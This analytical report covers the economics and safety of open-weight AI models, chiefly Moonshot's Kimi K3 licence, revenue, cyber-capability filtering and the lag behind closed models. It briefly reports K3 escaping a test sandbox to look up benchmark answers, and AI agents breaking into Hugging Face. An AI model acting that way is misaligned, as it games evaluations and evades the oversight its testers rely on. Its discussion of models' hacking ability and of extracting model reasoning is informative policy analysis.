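| Model on Moonshot's API | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | $3 | $15 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2 | $10 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro Highspeed | $4 | $20 |

Moonshot's standard rates are half those of Claude Opus 5.5 and Meta's Muse Wonder, but its Chinese rivals DeepSeek and Xiaomi charge even less.

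### What the licence asks of large companies

Moonshot published the K3 licence with the weights on Hugging Face. Metro Libre reports the same thresholds for K3.1 Pro.

The licence's main condition concerns "Model as a Service", which means giving other people access to a language model, or to fine-tuning, with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. If a company or any affiliate runs such a business and the whole group's revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 consecutive months, the company must sign an agreement with Moonshot before using the model for any commercial purpose. Separately, products with more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the model's name.

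| Who uses the weights | What the licence requires besides keeping its notices |
|---|---|
| A bank that runs the model for its own staff | Nothing |
| A small host whose group earned $15 million over the past year | Nothing |
| A cloud company that hosts language models and whose group earned more than $20 million | An agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use |
| A shopping app with 150 million monthly users that has the model built in | The model's name on the app's screen |
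| A customer of Moonshot or of a host it has certified | Nothing |

The main condition covers slightly more than hosting Kimi. Because it depends on what business a company runs, a large cloud company that already sells access to other language models would need an agreement even to build K3 into its own email program. The condition exempts services that only pass requests to other companies' hosts. It also exempts products that use the model only inside particular features, provided that their makers don't also run a large hosting business.

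### How much Moonshot earns

Moonshot is still a private company, so public information about its income comes from press reports, many of which cite unnamed people. They usually give a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) put Moonshot's run rate above $100 million in early March. According to Clubic's *Moonshot AI s'exporte à Singapour*, it rose from $300 million in June to more than $1 billion in August, after the launch of K3, and the company wants to reach $2 billion by the end of the year.

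In mid-October finanzen.ch's *Moonshot AI vor dem Börsengang* (2026) still gave revenue of about $1 billion. If both reports are right, revenue grew very little between August and October, though later reports may have repeated the August number. These figures also leave out what Moonshot spends on machines.

Investors have paid for most of the growth so far. Moonshot raised more than $2 billion in May from backers including the delivery company Meituan and the state-owned operator China Mobile, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). Alibaba is also a shareholder, although Moonshot's open models are among the strongest competitors to Alibaba's own Qwen models. Investors valued Moonshot at about $31.5 billion in the summer and about $50 billion in its latest round.

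Moonshot plans to go public in Hong Kong. It applied confidentially in September, according to The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*, which cited Chinese media. By 13 November, people familiar with the plans expected a listing in early 2027 that could raise up to $5 billion, though some investors feared that unsettled markets would delay it, according to wallstreet-online's *50 Milliarden*. A $50 billion valuation is about 50 times the reported run rate, so buyers would be paying mostly for income that Moonshot doesn't have yet.

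### What customers pay for when the weights are free

Moonshot can't have earned very much directly from the twelve days when it was the only host of K3.1 Pro. At an annual run rate of $1 billion, all of the company's products together bring in about $33 million in twelve days. The head start is worth more if customers connect their software to Moonshot's API during those days and then stay.

Moonshot also sells products that aren't in the download. The Highspeed version costs twice as much, and Moonshot says it gives equally good answers two to three times as fast. A customer with the weights could try to match that speed but would need the machines and engineers. The company also sells subscriptions to the Kimi apps and to Kimi Code, its programming tool, and bills them separately from the API. Subscribers pay for a finished program and don't need to know which parts of it are open.

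Computing capacity may be the most valuable thing Moonshot sells. CnTechPost reported that after the launch of K2.5, an earlier open model, some business customers offered spending commitments and prepayments of tens of millions of dollars for priority on Moonshot's machines. Since Moonshot could not serve everyone who wanted K3 (section 2), it loses little if some customers go to another host that pays it a share.

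Few customers can run K3.1 Pro without paying a host. Its weights take up about 5.6 terabytes in the usual format and 1.4 terabytes when compressed, according to ITHome, far more than any single consumer graphics card can hold. Moonshot does offer guidance on self-hosting in the 47-page technical report it published with K3, which covers the infrastructure needed to run that model, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. Huawei has adapted software so that K3.1 Pro runs on its own AI chips, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), which should help Chinese hosts that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips.

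The licence lets Moonshot earn money from those hosts. Reuters' *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* reported that Moonshot wanted up to 30% of what the three American cloud companies would earn from K3. At 30%, a host that charged Moonshot's own price of $15 per million output tokens would owe Moonshot $4.50 per million, and Moonshot would not have to supply any machines. The talks were at an early stage, and the parties still had to settle how to count tokens and who could see the data. Some smaller cloud companies had already signed similar agreements. In November Moonshot's head of international business, Giacomo Ficari, said the company was working with Amazon and Microsoft, but wallstreet-online's report of this gives no terms.

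A customer who pays for hosting can have fewer rights than one who downloads the model. Databricks, an American data company that hosts Kimi models, calls them "proprietary" in its terms of use and forbids customers from using the models' output to build competing AI systems. The Kimi K3 licence has no such ban.

Collecting fees also gives governments more influence over Moonshot. Webster and Xu point out that an American company can download free weights without dealing with Moonshot, but Washington can forbid a revenue-sharing contract. US officials accuse Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to help build K3 and of illegally acquiring Nvidia chips, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said he might put the company on a trade blacklist. Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance and credits changes to the model's architecture. If the United States did blacklist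 Moonshot, large American hosts probably could not sign the agreement the licence requires, so they could not lawfully offer the model.

### The missing cyberattack data

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training text and post-training practice tasks, but kept the model's general programming skills. The company said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (The Indian Express, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). K3 had already caused concern in August, when it escaped a test sandbox and looked up a benchmark's answers online (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

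Moonshot may also have had a legal motive. A week before the launch, China proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws. Moonshot must have started filtering before the draft appeared, because the filtering had to be done during training, but it may have known such rules were coming.

Moonshot then measured the effect on its internal test, in which a model has to find and exploit real software flaws in a controlled environment. The released model, K3.1 Pro, scored 81%, while a similar version without the precautions scored 90.5% (section 1), so the released model failed about twice as often. Even after the filtering, K3.1 Pro is much better at hacking than K3, the model people could already download from Moonshot, which solved only 33.3%. Much of the skill needed to exploit a flaw is probably ordinary programming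 skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

The comparison doesn't show how the model would perform after an attacker had trained it further. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can train it on the kind of hacking exercises that Moonshot left out. OpenAI tried this on gpt-oss and gained little, but that model was much weaker and mostly failed for other reasons. For K3.1 Pro, 90.5% may be a better guide than 81% to what a well-equipped attacker could reach.

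Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called Moonshot's account of the filtering unusually frank for a launch post, but noted that nobody outside the company could check its numbers until the weights came out. Since 4 November, any laboratory with enough computing power has been able to test the released model. Only Moonshot has the unfiltered version, so outsiders still cannot measure what the filtering achieved unless the company gives them access.

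Artificial Analysis tested the hosted K3.1 Pro on its Cyber Index shortly after the launch. Franzen reports that it scored 64%, compared with 41% for K3 and 57% for DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash. Moonshot's own test had put the DeepSeek model ahead, at 85.7%. The disagreement matters for judging the filtering, because only the independent index suggests that the released model adds to what people could already do with DeepSeek's.

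K3.1 Pro still appears to trail the best closed models. In figures published by Moonshot and reproduced by ITHome, it scored 74.7 on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 83 and 91, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 54.4.

Government testers examined K3 but do not appear to have published results for K3.1 Pro. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, released NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before it published the weights. K3 did not complete a full exploit on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so on 20, according to The Decoder. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed every step in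 one of ten attempts. The British institute concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended systems on its own if directed to and given initial access. NIST cautioned that its overall estimate for K3 was less certain than its estimates for other models because it rested on a single benchmark.

The institutes had time for this test because Moonshot delayed releasing the weights, though the result did not stop the release. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that the British institute also planned to run K3 through its 70 narrower cyber tests once the weights were public. It could run the same tests on K3.1 Pro.

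### DeepSeek and Z.ai

DeepSeek began as an offshoot of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, which paid for its early research, so it did not have to earn back its costs from its first models. In January 2025 it published R1 under the MIT licence, which let any host sell access to the model without paying DeepSeek and let other developers distil it. DeepSeek has since opened the weights of V4-Pro and V4.1-Flash, and it does not seem to have kept a stronger model for its own API.

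V4.1-Flash is cheaper than K3.1 Pro and well behind it on most of the tests in Moonshot's comparison, but it scores slightly higher on one coding benchmark, with 77.0 against 75.5. China Money Network reported a valuation of about $74 billion for DeepSeek in September, about 50% more than Moonshot's, although the two companies have been comparably open. Clubic reports that the US government has banned DeepSeek from all federal agencies.

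Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, develops the GLM models. It released GLM-5 under the MIT licence in February 2026 and later opened GLM-5.2, which the British institute counted among the strongest open models for cyber tasks. But in March 2026 it launched GLM-5-Turbo, a faster variant of GLM-5 for agents, as a closed product. Moonshot charges extra for a faster service that runs the same model as its standard service, whereas Z.ai withheld the faster variant itself.

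Chinese developers have begun to expect payment from open releases. TMTPost's *免费的代价* (2026), an article on the expansion of Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax abroad, says open-source licences are becoming a way to charge. The licence for Moonshot's K3 is the clearest case. According to Herald Business' *Kimi K3 is open-source, but most users will still pay*, Kevin Xu called Moonshot the first company to spell out such commercial requirements, but Mistral had already put a revenue limit on its flagship in April.

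### Would a listing or a technical lead end the policy?

Public shareholders might object to giving away a model that cost a great deal to train. Webster and Xu connect Moonshot's stricter K3 licence with its plan to go public. Wei Shen, an AI analyst at Counterpoint Research, called an open model "a powerful distribution strategy" but "not a complete business model". She thinks a listing can pay for the next round of training but cannot by itself create lasting income. If she is right, the pressure will continue after the shares are sold, because Moonshot will still need a source of income.

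Webster and Xu also give reasons for Moonshot to stay open. Its closed model failed, openness made it famous, and it lacks the machines to serve everyone. Some customers also won't send confidential data to a Chinese company's servers, so Moonshot can reach them only through the weights or through a host they trust. A listing would ease the shortage of machines if Moonshot spent the money on them, but it wouldn't address these customers' concerns about their data.

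Z.ai offers some evidence. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, opened GLM-5 a month later and opened GLM-5.2 in the summer. The fall in its shares around K3's launch, described in section 2, might push it towards closing its models, but a closed GLM would still have to compete with a free Kimi.

In Habibi's formal model (section 2), a technical lead can end the policy, because a company closes its AI model once its lead over the best open one is large enough. K3.1 Pro does not fit this theory well. Franzen expected it to become the world's strongest open model once the weights were out, and Moonshot published them anyway. Moonshot had already promised the weights, and its licence lets it collect fees from large hosts, an option that Habibi's theory leaves out. With hosts paying 30%, a company can open a model with a moderate lead and still earn something from it.

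Moonshot has never led the closed models overall, so nobody has seen whether it would still open its best model if it did. Its statement about hacking suggests one limit. If Moonshot means to avoid extending the frontier of cyber capability, it will have to remove more of that capability before each release as it nears the frontier. K3.1 Pro lost 9.5 points on Moonshot's test and still scored 48 points higher than K3. A model that matched GPT-6 Astra might need much deeper cuts, which could also damage the programming skills customers pay for, and at some point keeping the model closed might be simpler.

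Beijing could also decide the matter. Samm Sachs, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told the New York Times that the debate in China is about how to reconcile "conflicting signals" on the benefits of having its technology used worldwide. The government wants successful national companies, and free models spread Chinese technology faster than paid ones. But if the final export rules treated published weights as an export, Moonshot or DeepSeek might need permission to release a model that is good at finding software flaws.

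## How far the open models trail the closed ones

When a company withholds the weights of its flagship, the public's loss is the gap between that flagship and the best open model from any developer. This gap can be much smaller than the one between the flagship and the company's own open models, because Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and others keep publishing strong open models.

### What the Intelligence Index measures

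Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into its Intelligence Index. Version 5.0.1 gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge, according to the *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In one of the most heavily weighted tests, a model works through simulated business projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of files. Another has 3,000 factual questions and deducts points for invented answers.

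The tests are mostly text-based and mostly in English. Artificial Analysis measures image understanding, speech and ability in 16 languages separately. None of the nine tests covers hacking or weapons, so the index is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is.

Scores from different versions of the index can't be compared. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reported that Qwen3.8-Max scored 58 at its launch in August. By December, Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)* gave a September update of the same model 34 points. The score fell because Artificial Analysis had replaced easier tests with harder ones. Version 4.2, introduced in September, also gave more weight to private test questions, which developers cannot train on (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

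### Gaps inside one company

In June 2026, MEO Advisors, a firm that republishes the index, listed Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro at 57.2 points and its open Gemma 3 27B at 10.3. Google's real gap must be a good deal smaller, because Gemma 3 was eleven months older than that Gemini and Gemma 4 had already replaced it. Gemma 4 31B scored twice as high as the largest Gemma 3 on the science test described in section 4.

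Alibaba's gap was small in August. According to Willison, Qwen3.8-27B scored 52, six points below Qwen3.8-Max, although it has about a ninetieth as many weights. The gap has grown since Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max, which did much better than Qwen3.8-Max on Alibaba's own test of agents (section 3). The September update of Qwen3.8-Max is also proprietary, so the version people can download is older than the last one Alibaba sold under that name.

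Meta's open flagship, Muse Spark Open, also comes from a line of models that has fallen behind. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* gives the closed model of that name 37 points, below the median of 44 for comparable models, and recommends Muse Wonder instead. Muse Spark Open is related to the earlier Spark 1.2, so it probably scores no higher than 37. Meta charges as much for Wonder as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5, which suggests Meta considers Wonder a large improvement.

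The gap between one company's open and closed models can overstate how far open models trail, as OpenAI's case shows. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 and GPT-5 two days later. They score 140.8 and 150.0, about nine points apart, on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a composite score published by the research organisation Epoch AI. But Alibaba had released an open Qwen3 model in July that scores 145.8, so the best open model was only about four points behind GPT-5. These scores have wide margins of error, and the ranges for gpt-oss-120b and the Qwen3 model overlap.

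### The lag in months

The gap between the best open-weight and closed models widens and narrows with each release. In April 2026 it was six points on Artificial Analysis' index. *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro at 54 and GPT-5.5 at 60. In July, on a later version of the index, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 and Claude Fable 5 scored 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026). An Alibaba model scored 58 in August, two points below Claude Fable 5's July score, and Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth among all models in October.

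Epoch estimates that from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the leading model by an average of four months, or eight ECI points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

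The measured lag depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of those recalculations. If Epoch had used a stricter test and required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the lag would have been six months. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6, above GPT-5's 150.0 but below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached in November 2025. The margins of error for K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro overlap, so Epoch's test could treat them as level.

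Epoch gives two reasons why the true lag may be longer than measured. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers train harder for the public ones. Closed developers also don't always release their best models. The true lag could also be shorter, because people often test open models through third-party hosts, and a badly run copy can make a model look worse than it is.

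Other estimates of the lag are similar. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used outside data to estimate a general lag of four to eight months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Intelligence Index and found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a closed model 3.4 months older, but scored nine points below Claude Fable 5. These two figures are consistent because a lag in months measures how long ago closed models reached the open models' current level, not how much closed models have improved since.

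### Cyber abilities

AISI measured the lag for hacking separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), testing GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short tasks that ranged from beginner to expert level. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro about as well as one from five months earlier.

AISI also ran both models on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and was not the best closed model even when it came out.

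AISI concluded that the best open models trailed the closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It gave less weight to the simulated networks because it had few of them, and they lacked the active defenders and alarms of a well-protected company. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

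The lag had narrowed, but open models were still not close to the current leaders. AISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to models from November 2025 and February 2026, before GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever measured, in April. AISI cautioned that its result did not predict whether open models would make similar jumps. The American government's testers at CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models, though probably the most capable open model at its release. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in July but was still far behind the American leaders, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

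A newer estimate suggests that the lag has stopped shrinking. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model for cyber tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so their estimates don't prove that the lag has grown.

After that estimate, Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it says scored 74.7 on ExploitBench (section 8). According to The Decoder, the leading American models averaged about 76% in July. If the two figures are comparable, an open model had nearly reached that average by November. The lag is longer than the time between the two results, though, because the American models came out before the July test.

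Even a model that trails by half a year can be useful to attackers. Epoch reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 could take security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users and turn them into working attacks. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and the attacks required only one click from the victim.

### From a lag to a date

Suppose that in January a closed model first gains a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a well-defended company network without human help. If open models trail by four months, anyone can download a model with that ability in May. The other estimates give later dates.

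| Estimate | Lag | When anyone could download the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch, general ability, generous test | 4 months | May |
| Epoch, general ability, stricter test | 6 months | July |
| AISI, cyber tasks, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | May to August |
| Epoch, cyber tasks, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | July or August |

AISI calls this interval "preparation time", when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses. The interval is useful only if they get that access early. If the developer keeps the model to itself until March, defenders have two months before May instead of four.

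Suppose three developers plan to publish models with this ability: Company A on 1 May, Company B on 20 May and Company C on 1 September. If A keeps its model closed, the ability becomes downloadable on 20 May, only 19 days later. If A and B both keep their models closed, the date moves to 1 September. If all three do, nobody can download a model with the ability until someone else publishes one.

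A given level of capability becomes openly available when the first company releases the weights of a model that reaches it. If company A would have been first but withholds its weights, that date moves back to the next open release of an equally capable model. If A had planned to release its weights on 1 May and company B planned to release those of an equally capable model the same day, A's decision would cause no delay.

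### Distillation and third-party hosts

Rivals can start distilling a closed flagship on the day it goes on sale. This shortens the lag most for skills that appear in the outputs customers receive. A flagship that refuses to write attacks gives rivals little to copy, and its developer may offer its strongest hacking abilities only to selected users. The Decoder raised distillation as a possible explanation for K3's weakness at exploiting software flaws.

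That would help explain why open models are further behind in hacking than in general ability, but it can't be the whole explanation. They also trailed by about seven months on Epoch's test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly, a task closed models have no obvious reason to refuse.

Open developers can also learn from each other, because some licences, such as DeepSeek's for R1, permit distillation. One open release can therefore speed up later ones, including those from companies that were further behind.

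Third-party hosts shorten a different delay, the time between a model's release for download and when most people can use it. Through a host, a small company can use even the biggest open models within days of their release.

Some open models are very cheap to use this way. In August, Willison reported that DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 50 on the Intelligence Index at about $0.03 per task. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 59 in July and cost $1.04 per task, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). A customer who can accept the lower score pays less than a thirtieth as much per task.

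Low prices also help attackers. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, although V4-Pro didn't get as far. But an attacker who uses a host has less privacy than one who runs the weights, because the host can keep records, and the host can also close the account.

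### Hardware as a limit on who benefits

The largest open models need machines that few people own. The table shows how much memory four of them would need if their weights were heavily compressed, to half a byte each. The last column gives the number of 80 GB accelerators that would take. These figures cover only the weights, and a working system needs more.

| Model | Number of weights | Memory | Accelerators to hold the weights |
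|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 377 GB | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 14 GB | 1, or a good home graphics card |

A university or hospital group might be able to afford the machines to run GLM-5.2. Most would need an outside host to run Kimi K3, and would lose the privacy that makes open weights attractive to them.

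When a company publishes a model with trillions of weights, the direct benefit goes mainly to cloud companies, governments and large firms. Others benefit indirectly, from competition between the companies that host the model and from smaller models distilled from it. Well-funded attackers can also afford the hardware to run it (section 1).

The hardware barrier to any given level of ability doesn't last long. Epoch estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models of any kind within a year or less. In a more recent case, a model for a home computer caught up in a little over five months. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and it scored 51 on the Intelligence Index in July. Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 in August, on what appears to be the same version of the index. The index may overstate the small model's ability, for the reasons Epoch gives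 about public tests, and GPT-5.4 was not quite the best closed model of its time. Still, if a dangerous ability first appears in a model that needs 18 accelerators, people may be able to run a model with that ability at home within a year.

### When one company's choice matters to the public

Any one of the leading companies could remove most of the lag between open and closed models by releasing a strong open model. In July the closed leaders were Claude Fable 5 at 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 59, while the leading open model, GLM-5.2, was at 51. If OpenAI had published Sol's weights, the gap would have fallen from nine points to one, even if Anthropic had kept Fable 5 closed. A company usually can't keep an ability private on its own, because a competitor with the same ability can release it.

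When one company that trails the leaders withholds its weights, the best open score often changes little. In April, Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro tied at 54, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52. If Moonshot had withheld K2.6, the best open score would still have been 54. If Xiaomi had also withheld its model, the score would have fallen to 52. All three companies would have had to withhold their models to make much difference, so anyone who wants to slow the spread of an ability has to influence the whole group. China's proposed export controls could do that, because they would apply to Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Xiaomi.

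Meta withheld the weights of Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, when the best open model in Epoch's table was probably GLM-5.1. Spark scores 155.1 on the ECI and GLM-5.1 scores 149.9, so an open Spark would have raised the best open score by about five points. By 17 June, GLM-5.2 was available and scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, eight points above the original Spark. By that measure, Meta's decision delayed public access to an equally good open model by at most about ten weeks.

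One closure can also make another more likely. In Habibi's theory (section 2), a company closes its model when it is far enough ahead of the best free one. If Moonshot stopped publishing its weights, DeepSeek would have a larger lead over whatever remained free, and so more reason to stop too. The first closure would then matter much more than one would expect from the scores, though no such chain of closures had happened by early December 2026.

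Some people depend on one company's models even when others score the same, because the index leaves out things they need. Alibaba removed image input from its open Qwen3.8-Max, so a user who needs it from a large open model has to choose Kimi K3.1 Pro or Muse Spark Open. Two models with equal scores may also differ greatly in Yoruba or Burmese. If Google stopped publishing Gemma, an app that uses its speech input on a phone would keep its current copy. To replace it with something better, the developer would need a model that is just as small and accepts audio, and index scores wouldn't help find one.

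## Whether money or safety keeps the best models closed

The table lists nine decisions by date, with the reason each company gave, the commercial pressure on it and what it did about safety.

| Decision | What the company withheld | Reason it gave | Commercial pressure | Safety action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, Codestral, May 2024 | Commercial use | Other companies earned high margins from its models | It needed income to pay for research | None tied to the licence |
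| OpenAI, o3, August 2025 | The weights, while it opened gpt-oss | None in its gpt-oss study | o3 was a paid product | Tested gpt-oss after hostile fine-tuning |
| xAI, Grok 3, February 2026 | The weights, past a promised date | None | Little, since newer models had replaced it | None announced |
| Meta, Muse Spark, April 2026 | The weights, until October | Hinted in August that its new unit had not been ready | It trailed its rivals after spending heavily | Rated Spark high risk before safeguards |
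| Google, Gemma 4, April 2026 | Gemini, and any Gemma above 31 billion weights | Gemma's sizes suit common hardware | Rival clouds could host an open Gemini | Tested each Gemma before release |
| Alibaba, Qwen3.8-Max, August 2026 | Image input, and free use by large hosts and rival assistants | None | Kimi K3 was free and nearly as good | None offered as a reason |
| Mistral, Large 4, October 2026 | Hosting rights, and a version for penetration testing | Security tests, for a 23-day delay | Cloud companies could have hosted it without paying | Checks who may use the testing version |
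| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Free hosting by large companies, and some hacking skill | Not extending the frontier of cyber capability | A planned share listing and too few machines | Removed attack data from training |
| Alibaba, Qwen4-Max, November 2026 | The weights | None reported | Ambitious targets for cloud revenue | Removed attack data from training |

Only Mistral gave a plainly commercial reason for keeping a flagship closed, and none of these companies publicly cited a dangerous test result. They have reasons to stay vague, since citing revenue would annoy the developers they want to attract, and citing danger would require them to explain why they still sell the model. Their actions are therefore better evidence of their motives than their announcements.

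### What each explanation predicts

If a company decides based on money, we would expect it to close its best model when that model is clearly better than the free ones and the company's income targets depend on selling access. It would open the model, or the next one, once free rivals catch up. Its licences would restrict companies that could take its customers and do little about people who would misuse the model.

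If safety is the deciding reason, a company should withhold a model's weights after finding that the model could help someone do serious harm, and keep withholding them even when a competitor releases the weights of a similar model and customers start to leave. It should also say in advance what finding would stop a release, because a company that sets the limit afterwards can choose one that suits its business.

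A developer's response to competition doesn't clearly show whether money or safety drives its decisions. OpenAI partly justified releasing gpt-oss by comparing it with models people could already download, and a developer that reasons this way will release more as its rivals do. Outsiders could take this for a commercial motive even if nobody at the company had mentioned revenue. A published safety threshold can instead make a commercial decision look like a safety one, since a company can choose a threshold that none of its models will reach for years.

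### The case for money

Alibaba's release of Qwen3.8-Max is the best evidence for the commercial account. Alibaba announced it less than three weeks after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, and Meta promised an open Muse Spark a week later. Worry about misuse was rising because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, so a company guided mainly by safety would have had more reason to wait in August than in the spring.

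Customers were using open models heavily by then. Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* cites figures from Vercel, whose gateway passes customers' requests to many models. Open-weight models handled a record 62% of the gateway's tokens on 22 August and 54% on 25 August. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and was arguing for Chinese open models, and one gateway is not the whole market, but the figures suggest why a company with a closed flagship might have felt it was missing out on customers.

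Alibaba had also kept models closed when it was doing well. In September 2025 it sold Qwen3-Max without releasing the weights, and a preview had already ranked third on a public text leaderboard, ahead of one version of GPT-5, The Decoder reported.

Jordamøn (2026), in *The open-source runway*, gives the fullest commercial explanation of Alibaba's move to closed models. The article appeared in April, after Alibaba had launched three closed models in three days. By then its free models had been downloaded more than a billion times, and outside developers had made over 113,000 variants. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, had argued that developers who ran Qwen on their own machines would also need cloud computing for their finished products. Alibaba then set a target of $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years, which would take growth of more than 40% a year. It raised its cloud storage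 prices by up to 34% and launched Wukong, an agent platform for businesses, as an outlet for its closed models. On this reading, Alibaba released closed models because its free ones had built a large enough audience for it to start charging.

Jordamøn's most useful evidence is Alibaba's handling of its video generators. Alibaba published the full weights of Wan 2.1 and 2.2, which people downloaded more than 30 million times, but offered version 2.5 and its successors only through its cloud. More than 100 developers backed a request for the newer weights without getting them. Video generators can be used to fake footage of real people, among other harms, but they can't help anyone break into a network or make a weapon. Alibaba still closed the newer versions, much as it had closed its best language models.

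The licences also fit the commercial explanation. Alibaba, Moonshot and Mistral all set conditions for companies that host their large models. A licence meant to prevent harm would list forbidden uses, as Google's terms for Gemma did until April 2026.

Fear of copying is another commercial motive, and it can outlast a model's sales. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argues that the leading American laboratories keep even their older models closed partly because they fear distillation. A developer can fight copying when a model runs on its own servers. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), in October Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to copy Claude and stopped users from altering the history of a conversation, which had helped them extract the model's reasoning. A developer can't add such a restriction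 to downloaded copies, which may be part of why xAI never published Grok 3, although xAI hasn't said so.

Meta's decision in April to keep Spark closed fits the commercial account less well, because Spark was behind both the closed leaders and, on some tests, the best open models. Meta probably still had commercial reasons, since it wanted to improve its own apps without improving everyone else's. But if closing a model can be profitable even without a lead over the free ones, the commercial account becomes harder to prove wrong.

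### The case for safety

The safety argument starts from the fact that a release can't be undone, which Tse and colleagues and Casper and colleagues both stress in their work on managing open-weight risk. A careful developer would therefore withhold a model it suspected was dangerous well before any test proved it, so the lack of a published finding of danger would be weak evidence of its motives.

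Concern about safety is reasonable. Ding and Anderson write in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike reported in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. They also quote Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, who expects models' hacking ability, and soon their biological ability, to reach a level "where it's actually possible to do harm".

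The clearest sign that a company will give up sales for safety is Anthropic's decision to let only selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, for defensive security work. Many other customers would presumably pay for it, and the commercial account doesn't predict that a company will turn them away. But Anthropic doesn't publish the weights of its Claude models anyway, so its decision to restrict paid access doesn't show what would make an open developer stop publishing weights.

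Among developers that do publish weights, safety has mostly changed what they release and when. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss for more tests, then released it. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before launching it in November, as Moonshot had done with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ding and Anderson also report that Z.ai did security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before releasing GLM-5.3's weights in August.

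Meta came closest to doing what the safety account predicts. It has published thresholds, it rated Spark high risk in April, and it opened a version in October only after more safety training. But in the April tests, an open model that people could already download did slightly better than Spark on biology. So if Meta closed Spark because of the risk, closing it did little to reduce it.

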